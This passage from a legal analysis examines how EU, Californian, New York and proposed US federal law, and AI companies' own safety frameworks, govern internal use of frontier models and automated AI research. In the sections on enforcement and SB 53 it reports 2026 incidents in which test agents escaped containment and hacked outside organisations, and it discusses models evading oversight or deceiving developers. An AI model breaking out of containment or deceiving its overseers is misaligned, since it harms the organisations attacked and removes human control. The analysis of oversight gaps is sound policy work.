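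The reply about Recital 97 is persuasive for a coding agent that staff use every day, but it relies on a recital to extend an article, and Pistillo mentions the same recital's exception for internal processes only in a footnote. A company could argue that most of its internal use is either prototyping or a purely internal process. The answer would depend on how the model is used. An engineer who uses an agent to ship code is not prototyping the agent, and if customers receive the code, the process is not purely internal. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, concedes that internal models are "not obviously" within the Act's scope.

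A different objection relies on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is on the market or in service. Pistillo thinks this fits his account, because the exemption ends when a company puts a system into service, which includes doing so for its own use. The company could train and evaluate a new agent without duties under the Act, but the exemption would end once staff began using it for its intended purpose. Wernick and Meding likewise describe the provision as giving companies relative freedom to experiment, provided the product complies when they commercialise it.

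Article 2(8) is hard to apply. Michèle Finck, who leads the law and AI chair at the University of Tübingen, argues that the Act's research exemptions are ambiguous and leave researchers unsure when their work is exempt. She calls for clearer guidance, and Interoperable Europe reports that others have too. Pistillo is unsure whether "development" includes all of pretraining and post-training. The line between research and deployment is especially unclear when a dozen employees try an agent on their real work for a week, since they are both testing the agent and using it for what it was built to do.

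*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary tests outside a laboratory. This limit resembles the containment rules in chemical law, but its main purpose is to regulate planned trials, such as testing a high-risk system on real job applicants. It gives much less guidance on a test that was supposed to stay in the laboratory and didn't.

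### Science and product development

Article 2(6) gives stronger protection than Article 2(8) because it still applies after a system comes into use, but it is much narrower. The provider must develop the system specifically for scientific research and use it for nothing else. Kostov (2026) observes that the words "sole purpose" separate this work from more product-oriented research. Under Recital 25, other systems stay covered by the Act even when people use them for research.

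The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo borrows REACH's distinction between scientific and product-oriented research, and takes two tests from it, scale and purpose. Interpretability studies and work on model organisms pass both, because researchers can do them on a laboratory scale and they do not directly improve a product. Another of his examples of scientific research is a model that Google DeepMind helped build to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. Research to make chips run more efficiently, or to train away weaknesses in existing AI systems, would count as product-oriented.

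Pistillo points out problems with both tests. Some of the purest science is done on a huge scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and Europe may not want to exclude AI from projects of that size. Purpose is hard to judge because a discovery can have uses that nobody planned. If an AI system tests a new theory of learning and the company later builds its next model on the result, it is unclear whether the work was scientific. Finck has compared the Act to the EU's data protection law, which has a recital that counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Under a definition that broad, much of the work at AI companies could qualify.

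Wernick and Meding add that some commentators would treat work at a company unit such as Google Health as scientific research in certain circumstances. This seems right, because people can do science while working for a company. But the words "sole purpose" would still exclude a model from the exemption if the same company also uses it to write its software.

The most useful part of the comparison with REACH is probably "controlled conditions", which Pistillo treats as part of scale. An experiment's size doesn't determine how well it is contained, since even a small one can have unintended internet access. Commission guidance on Article 2(6) could require containment whatever the project's size, which would bring the exemption closer to its purpose.

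The Act also treats publication almost the opposite way from US export law, which does not control weights that anyone can download. Under the AI Act, posting a model online can count as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. Wernick and Meding worry that university researchers could take on a manufacturer's duties by sharing a model alongside a paper, which AI conferences encourage them to do. A company that keeps a far more capable model secret may have a better claim to be exempt, which would be an odd result for a law meant to protect science.

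### Duties that reach back before release

Even if the Act does not apply to a model until release, it can require the company to have taken precautions before then. The main source for this is the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025.

According to Pistillo, signatories to the Code agree to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before the model is on the market. They may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also report to the AI Office how they have used the model and expect to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and Recital 110 of the Act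 mentions risks from models that train other models.

Under the Commission's guidelines, this lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run and includes the company's later training of that model. A company that started pretraining a model in January and released it in September would therefore have to consider the model's risks during the eight months in between, when the company's own staff might be the only users.

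This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which says that the Act does not apply to development before release. One possible reading is that the duty becomes enforceable at release but also covers the period before it. The company might face no penalty in March for skipping a risk assessment, but in September it would have to show that it had assessed the risks throughout. Under this reading, a model that the company never releases could escape the duty, because nobody could ever ask for the assessment.

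Pistillo warns that these early duties do not mean the Act covers internal deployment. The Code explains what a company must do for a model that the Act covers, and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to other models. But for a model that the company plans to put on the market, the distinction may make little practical difference.

### The two-week notice

The Act also imposes a duty that can begin before anyone uses the model. It presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this threshold or the provider learns that it will.

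Suppose a company decides on March 1 to start training a model on May 1, using 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the model will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, around May 30. The company already knows this on March 1, so its notice is due by March 15, more than six weeks before training begins.

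The legislators chose this timing because companies have to reserve computing for a large training run well in advance. The timing makes the notice one of the earliest triggers in any AI law, and one of the easiest to apply, because nobody has to decide whether the model is in research or in use. The company can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also decide on its own to designate a model as posing systemic risk, for example after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. The Future of Life Institute explains that such an alert needs a simple majority of the panel.

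The duty to give notice under Article 52 applies to general-purpose models, and Article 3(63) excludes research prototypes that have not reached the market. The sensible reading is that the duty applies at least to models that the company plans to market. If every model were outside the definition until release, a duty to give notice of a threshold that the company merely expects to meet would make little sense. A company could still argue that it owes no notice for a model it intends to keep as a prototype. For a model intended only for internal use, the answer again depends on whether that use counts as putting it on the market.

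The Commission also learns from a notice only that a model exists or soon will exist. It does not learn when employees will get access, what permissions their agents will have or whether the company has tested them.

### An interpretability model, a coding agent and an automated researcher

Article 2(6) exempts a small model that a team trains on an isolated machine only to study how neural networks represent grammar, because the model is built and used solely for scientific research. It is probably not a general-purpose model anyway, since the Commission's guidelines suggest 10^23 operations as a rough minimum for one. The exemption would end if the company later used the model to monitor its coding agents.

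The answer is less clear if the team studies the company's strongest unreleased model, which the company did not build solely for science. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that a purpose-built research system might qualify for the exemption even if the model inside it doesn't. That would exempt the team's experiments without exempting everything else the company does with the model.

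The Act most clearly covers a coding agent that staff use in Dublin. The company has put the agent into service for its own use in the Union, its staff there make it a deployer, and writing software for a product is not scientific research. Because the agent is not high-risk, the company's duties depend mainly on the model. If the agent writes much of the code in a product that customers use, that use is hard to describe as purely internal, so the model would be treated as placed on the market under Recital 97. The company would then have the duties for general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk if the model is above the threshold. If the agent only tidies up the office's internal scripts, the company could avoid these duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Under Recital 97, such models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, which seems to include models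 used only internally.

Suppose an automated researcher runs in California, designs training methods for the company's next model and sends its findings to engineers in Dublin. The company isn't using the system in the Union, so it has not put the system into service there. But the engineers are using its output there, so Article 2(1)(c) covers the system. Pistillo gives a very similar example. Article 2(6) doesn't exempt the system, because the findings are meant to improve a product.

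This coverage is thin, however. Article 2(1)(c) doesn't mention general-purpose models, and Recital 97 treats a model as marketed only if the system containing it is on the market or in service. Article 3(11) ties being in service to use in the Union. Read literally, the Act covers the automated researcher as a system that is not high-risk, and so imposes almost no requirements on it. The company could avoid even those few requirements by keeping the findings in California. It would have the full duties if it also sold the same model in Europe, and would have them for the next model if it released that one there. But the Act provides the least protection during AI research automation, perhaps the most consequential internal use.

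### The AI Office's first inquiry

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. It also announces a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations. This channel is valuable for internal deployment because outsiders can rarely see how companies use their models internally.

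Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedural rules, which have been in force since August 10. They cover how companies must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts and how a company can respond to preliminary findings. These powers apply only to models the Act covers, so they do not settle whether the Commission can inspect a prototype that will never be released.

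Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

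In a speech in Dublin on October 14, Virkkunen said that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The research exemption is premised on this kind of containment.

On the same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post about the Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) puts the requests to the two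 companies in October, so they may have been separate from the August letters. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. The answer could matter legally, because the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the Union market.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during testing, which Article 2(8) exempts. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the inquiry gave Bloomberg the opposing view. They said the incidents could count as a failure by the companies to properly assess the risks of internal research, even if the tests themselves were exempt.

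The lawyers' argument is weaker for models that the companies also sell. Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model is on the market or in service, so it would not protect tests run after the company began selling the model in the Union. Some of OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and one of the Anthropic models involved was Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 shares its model with the publicly available Fable 5, so it would be hard to argue that one was on the market and the other was still in research. For tests before release, the Commission could still rely on the duty to assess risk throughout the model's life.

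The lawyers have a much stronger case on the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI never planned to release it, and Article 2(8) exempts testing. The Commission could try to show that staff were also using the prototype for ordinary work. It could also ask whether OpenAI built the prototype from the same pretraining run as a model on sale, since the Commission's guidelines would then treat the two as one model. If neither is true, the Commission would have to argue that a company must manage the systemic risks of a model it has neither marketed nor put into service, and the text gives little support for that.

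The exercise probably did not become real-world testing, which Article 2(8) does not exempt, when the agents reached live systems. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company meant its agents to attack real organisations. Because the rule was written for planned trials, it would be a poor basis for punishing an accident.

The European Commission seems to be taking the wider question seriously. It says it convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on October 9 to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The last subject almost entirely concerns internal use.

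As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open them that month, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. If the Commission brings a case only over models that the companies also sell, no court will need to decide whether the Act covers the prototype.

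## United States law: when internal use becomes "extensive"

Congress has not passed a general AI law like the EU's. The main American rules for frontier models come from California and New York. Unlike the EU AI Act, both states' laws explicitly mention internal use. They require a large developer to assess the risks of using its own models, and to review those risks when it decides to use a model "extensively", a word neither law defines.

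### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

*California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the law's full text. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, so the law can cover a company before its model is usable. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar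 year.

The revenue test is poorly suited to internal use. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence, could train a frontier model and use it internally for years without counting as a large developer. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate the model. A company that deploys a new model must publish a transparency report, which for a large developer includes summaries of its risk assessments. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that is only used inside the company.

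Other duties do not depend on deployment. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. This means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Three of the ten topics in the framework concern models inside the company:

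- how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
- how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff;
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Only the first of these uses the word "extensively". The company must therefore have a way to assess the risks of internal use on any scale, and it must send summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months unless the company gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing.

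A company could start using a model internally and release it to the public within the three months between summaries. Suppose it sends a summary on March 31, gives its staff a new model on April 1 and releases the model six weeks later, which is about how long Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it. The next summary is due on June 30, so the state could learn about the risks of internal use about seven weeks after the public gets the model.

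Incident reports are due sooner. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and must state whether the incident involved internal use. But the definition is narrow. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if somebody is killed or hurt, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone or causing anywhere near $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report the break-in to California unless the agents had also deceived the company in this way.

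A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. Whistleblower protections may do more to expose dangerous internal use. They cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, who can tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. They apply to foundation models of any size, released or not.

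On the default schedule, a company covered since January would have sent California at least three summaries by December 2026. The public cannot read them because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must report annually to the legislature and the governor, but its reports will contain anonymised information about incidents, not about ordinary internal use. The best public evidence of how companies interpret "extensively" is therefore the frameworks they publish.

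### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, in a very different form from the one the legislature first passed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

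The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original text and replaces it with one modelled on SB 53. It has the same thresholds, the same definition of "deploy" and the same phrase about extensive internal use. The differences are mostly a little stricter:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or having reason to believe so |
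| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Registration | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York requires a company to register before it develops or operates a model, so the duty applies before release. But the company only has to give its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and renew the statement every two years or when those details change. The state will therefore learn which companies are building frontier models, but not which models their staff are using.

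New York is also more likely than California to explain what "extensively" means. Its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. SB 53 gives California's emergency office the much narrower power to decide which federal rules on incident reporting can stand in for the state's. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of three terms, but "extensively" isn't one of them.

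Neither state exempts a company's research. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, but an AI company running the same experiment would not qualify. Basing the exemption partly on who does the research avoids much of the argument over the EU's research exemptions, although the thresholds for computing and revenue already exclude nearly all academic work.

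### Three readings of "extensively"

Suppose an AI company with 5,000 employees finishes a model in March. For six weeks, 40 researchers use it to develop the next model. Each runs 50 agents around the clock, and the agents can change training code and start training runs. In May the researchers switch to a newer model, and the company gives the March model to 4,000 staff as a chat assistant that can read documents but cannot change anything. They use it for an average of five hours a week each.

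"Extensively" could refer to the number of users, the share of the company's work that the model does, or the breadth of its permissions.

| Reading | 40 researchers | 4,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 0.8% of employees: not extensive | 80% of employees: extensive |
| Share of work | 336,000 agent-hours a week, compared with 200,000 hours worked by all employees: extensive | In use for 10% of employees' hours: doubtful |
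| Breadth of permissions | Can change code and start training runs: extensive | Can only read: not extensive |

Counting users is the easiest way to decide whether internal use is "extensive", and it probably matches most people's first reading of the word. It also gives the worst result here, because the company would not have to review the model's risks until after its most dangerous use had ended. A company could keep the number of users low indefinitely by letting a few people direct thousands of agents.

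The share of work fits the wording better. "Extensively" describes how much the company uses the model, including work an agent does overnight with nobody watching. But that share is hard to measure, because an agent-hour is not equivalent to an hour of human work and the answer can depend on what counts as the model's contribution. At Anthropic, the 26% of AI research and development that Claude led in August might count as extensive use, and the more than 90% on which it at least collaborated surely would.

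Permissions relate most closely to the harm the law is meant to prevent. SB 53 mentions models that circumvent oversight, and courts must construe the law "liberally" to serve its purposes, so a judge might well consider permissions. But it would be strange to call a single agent's use "extensive" just because the agent can change one critical system. Permissions seem more useful as a reason to lower the threshold for the share of work than as a complete definition of "extensive" use.

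The company is the first to define "extensive" use, because it writes the framework. If the framework defines it as use by more than 1,000 employees, use by the 40 researchers doesn't qualify. The attorney general could argue that such a framework doesn't comply with the law, but would have to persuade a court without a legal definition of "extensive" to rely on. But a company that adopts a strict definition is bound by it, because failing to follow its own framework is a violation.

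Even a good definition might not produce a review at the right time, because SB 53 connects the review to a "decision". If the company adds ten users a day until it reaches 4,000, it may never formally decide to use the model extensively. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems have no natural checkpoints, so the framework would need to create some, such as a review before agents can first change training code.

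### SB 1047's stricter line

California nearly adopted a rule that would have made these calculations unnecessary. The legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to meet its main duties before releasing a model or using it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model". Using a model to comply with state or federal law was also exempt.

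Before any other use, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and it had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not use the model, even internally. SB 53 contains no such prohibition. Within 30 days of the first use, a senior officer had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance.

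The most important words in the formula are "the covered model", because the 40 researchers are using the March model to train a different one. Their use therefore isn't exclusively related to training or evaluating the March model, and the duties would have begun with the first researcher on the first day. SB 1047 would thus have covered AI research automation, which might count as the use of a research tool by analogy with American chemical law. It would also have covered a lawyer who used the model to draft one contract.

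This is a clearer line than "extensively", but whether "reasonable evaluation" covers staff trying out a model on their real work is open to argument. The word "exclusively" helps, because an engineer who tests a coding agent by shipping its code is also getting work done, so the use is not only evaluation. A company could still have a model produce data for that model's further training without leaving the exemption, even if the training made the model much more capable.

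SB 1047 also imposed duties that began before training. The developer needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down, and a safety protocol that addressed the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous one. But some provisions were written as if the model would eventually be released. For example, the developer had to keep test records for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years, which set no clear period for a model that stayed inside the company.

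The strongest objection to the formula is that it would have treated a trivial use like a dangerous one. A company that wanted to let an accountant try a new model on one spreadsheet would have needed the same assessment as one about to automate its research. Since AI companies test their strongest models for dangerous abilities anyway, the assessment might have added little work, but companies would have been under pressure to rush it so that staff could start work. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly quotes a warning that early rules based on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared.

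### Federal bills before and after the 2026 incidents

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". Under this definition, the company does not deploy the model by giving it to the 40 researchers or the 4,000 staff.

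Only the deployment ban in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) depends on that definition. A developer would also have to take part in the programme and, on request, give the Secretary of Energy its code, training data, weights and other details. These duties would apply to anyone who designs or owns a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to begin training it. The penalty for breaking them would be at least $1 million a day. The government could therefore request the weights of a model that only 40 people had used. But the bill would not require the company to announce that the model existed or to delay internal use until the tests were finished. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and was still a proposal in February 2026.

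A newer House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is much more explicit about internal use. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. It borrows most of its structure from the state laws but drops "extensively". A large developer would have to review its risk assessments to determine "whether to internally utilize such model". The review would have to happen before the first researcher used the March model for work, assuming that evaluating a model doesn't already count as "utilizing" it. The bill leaves that question open.

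The bill would also require companies to register, provide summaries of internal risk every three months by default, and have an annual audit of whether they follow their frameworks. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess at least every six months whether their safeguards were adequate. Those assessments would explicitly cover internal use. A loss of control would count as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify, and OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

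Its most powerful provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order could last up to 45 days, followed by renewable orders of up to 90 days each. The Secretary could tailor the order, for instance by stopping the 40 researchers' agents from starting training runs while leaving the researchers free to study the model. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the original model's output.

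This would become the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export letter for that purpose, as it arguably did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The new procedure would give the company a hearing, written reasons and eventually a court review, and it would cover dangers that involve no foreigners. But somebody would have to notice the emergency first, and the ordinary reports could arrive too late. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and they had taken no recorded action as of September.

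The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Building such a system would be illegal, regardless of whether the company had released it or how many employees used it. The bill has not become law.

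In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would apply directly to AI research automation and could let the 4,000 staff keep their chat assistant. It would also need a threshold, as "extensively" does. The 40 researchers' agents are plainly helping to build a better model, but so was Claude when it found the flag that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs. If any help counts, the ban would cover most programming at AI companies. A ban on only fully autonomous research would not have covered any of the work that Anthropic measured in August, even the 26% that Claude led. Congress would have to set the threshold between these two readings and find a way to measure it.

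### Would federal law replace the state laws?

Federal law can override, or "pre-empt", state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that a 2025 proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed it from a larger package by 99 votes to 1. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later, narrower proposal, which Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June before they introduced the FRONTIER Act.

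In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act, a federal draft under debate that summer, the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state AI laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft defined frontier models and catastrophic risk much as the state laws did, but set heavier penalties, of up to $1 million a day.

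The FRONTIER Act's own pre-emption clause, which has no expiry date, would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act falls within those areas. California could argue that its law isn't "new" because it came first, but the clause also bans enforcement, which suggests that it is meant to cover existing laws too. The state could also argue that the clause doesn't apply to internal use, because it mentions the development, training, evaluation and release of models but not their internal use. This argument is weaker, because the clause covers disclosing the results of any test for catastrophic risk, and its definition of a developer includes one that builds models "for internal use". SB 53's protections for whistleblowers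 would probably survive, since they fall outside all three areas.

For internal use, losing the state laws in this way would be a reasonable trade once the federal duties were working, because the federal duties are stronger in nearly every respect. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the rules. However, the pre-emption clause as drafted has no delayed start, while companies would have at least a year to write their federal frameworks and complete their first audits. States could therefore lose the power to enforce their own frameworks before the federal ones existed. Congress could fix this with one sentence that kept the state laws in force until the federal duties began.

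## The rules AI companies set for their own internal use

Under current federal law, most decisions about an unreleased model follow rules its developer wrote. California now requires large developers to publish such rules, and New York soon will, but the companies had them years earlier. Anthropic wrote its first rules in September 2023 and has revised them many times. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since July 8. OpenAI has had a *Preparedness Framework* since 2023 and updated it in April 2025. Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

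All three documents are based on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company says it will add safeguards. Each has at least one threshold for automating AI research, which a model can cross even if no customer ever uses it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or automation is doubling the pace of AI progress | "High": the model is like a very good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. "Critical": it can fully automate AI research | AI speeds up AI development well beyond historical rates, or can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI |
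| What crossing it leads to | Fuller logs, security research, alignment tests and public reports | High: tighter security. Critical: safeguards during development too | Tighter security, and a reasoned case that the risk is acceptable before large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

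### Whether the rules begin before internal use

OpenAI generally requires adequate safeguards for a model with High capability "before deployment", and for one with Critical capability "during development" as well, according to a company statement quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*. Whether the rule covers internal deployment depends on the danger. For biological and chemical weapons, the safeguards against misuse apply only to external deployment, according to a 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. For cyberattacks, a High model probably also needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment.

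OpenAI requires only security controls when a model reaches High capability in self-improvement. These controls make the model's weights harder to steal, but they don't limit what the company's own agents may do. OpenAI therefore puts fewer conditions on internal use when a model is good at AI research than when it is good at hacking, although AI research is mostly an internal use.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal models with significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes internal models it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

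The 30 days start when the company determines that a model poses the extra risk, not when staff first use the model. If staff start using a model on March 1 and the company makes that determination on March 20, the public analysis is due on April 19. By then the model may have been doing research for seven weeks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review before internal deployment, but the policy sets no minimum length for it.

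### How much faster AI research would have to go

Anthropic's second test is whether the pace of progress has doubled, meaning that two years of normal progress happen in one. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing each year and become three times as efficient with it. Together these give a ninefold gain in one year and an 81-fold gain in two, so the pace has doubled if the 81-fold gain arrives in a single year.

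Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough to cross the threshold, because a shortage of chips, for example, could keep progress from doubling. So when employees estimated in March that Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output, they weren't reporting that Anthropic had crossed it.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher. One way to reach it is for AI to produce a full generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A company using Anthropic's definition would therefore react when progress reached twice the normal pace, while a company using OpenAI's could reach five times the normal pace before the strictest rules applied.

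Both thresholds are hard to measure. Anthropic has to compare progress with what it would have expected without much help from AI, then judge whether automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the difference, since more chips or staff could also have caused it. A company that waited for clear evidence might not recognise the acceleration until it had lasted a year, so Anthropic's definition sensibly also covers a doubling that the company only expects.

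### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic used that provision. The draft prospectus for its planned public share sale had warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment was about that model, while the amendment was about where the company's research is heading.

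METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had unusually good access for this work. The public has much less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers.

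Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy lists what the company plans to do at this level, including ambitious security projects and an "eyes on everything" system, in which AI checks logs of all critical development work for threats from people and models. Some of this work had started long before Anthropic crossed the threshold. The company had launched the security projects by April, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026).

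The policy also requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. But in November Anthropic based its determination on future models. On a literal reading of the policy, then, the company has crossed the threshold but has no model that triggers the required review. Anthropic may not read its policy this way, and it has been getting outside reviews anyway.

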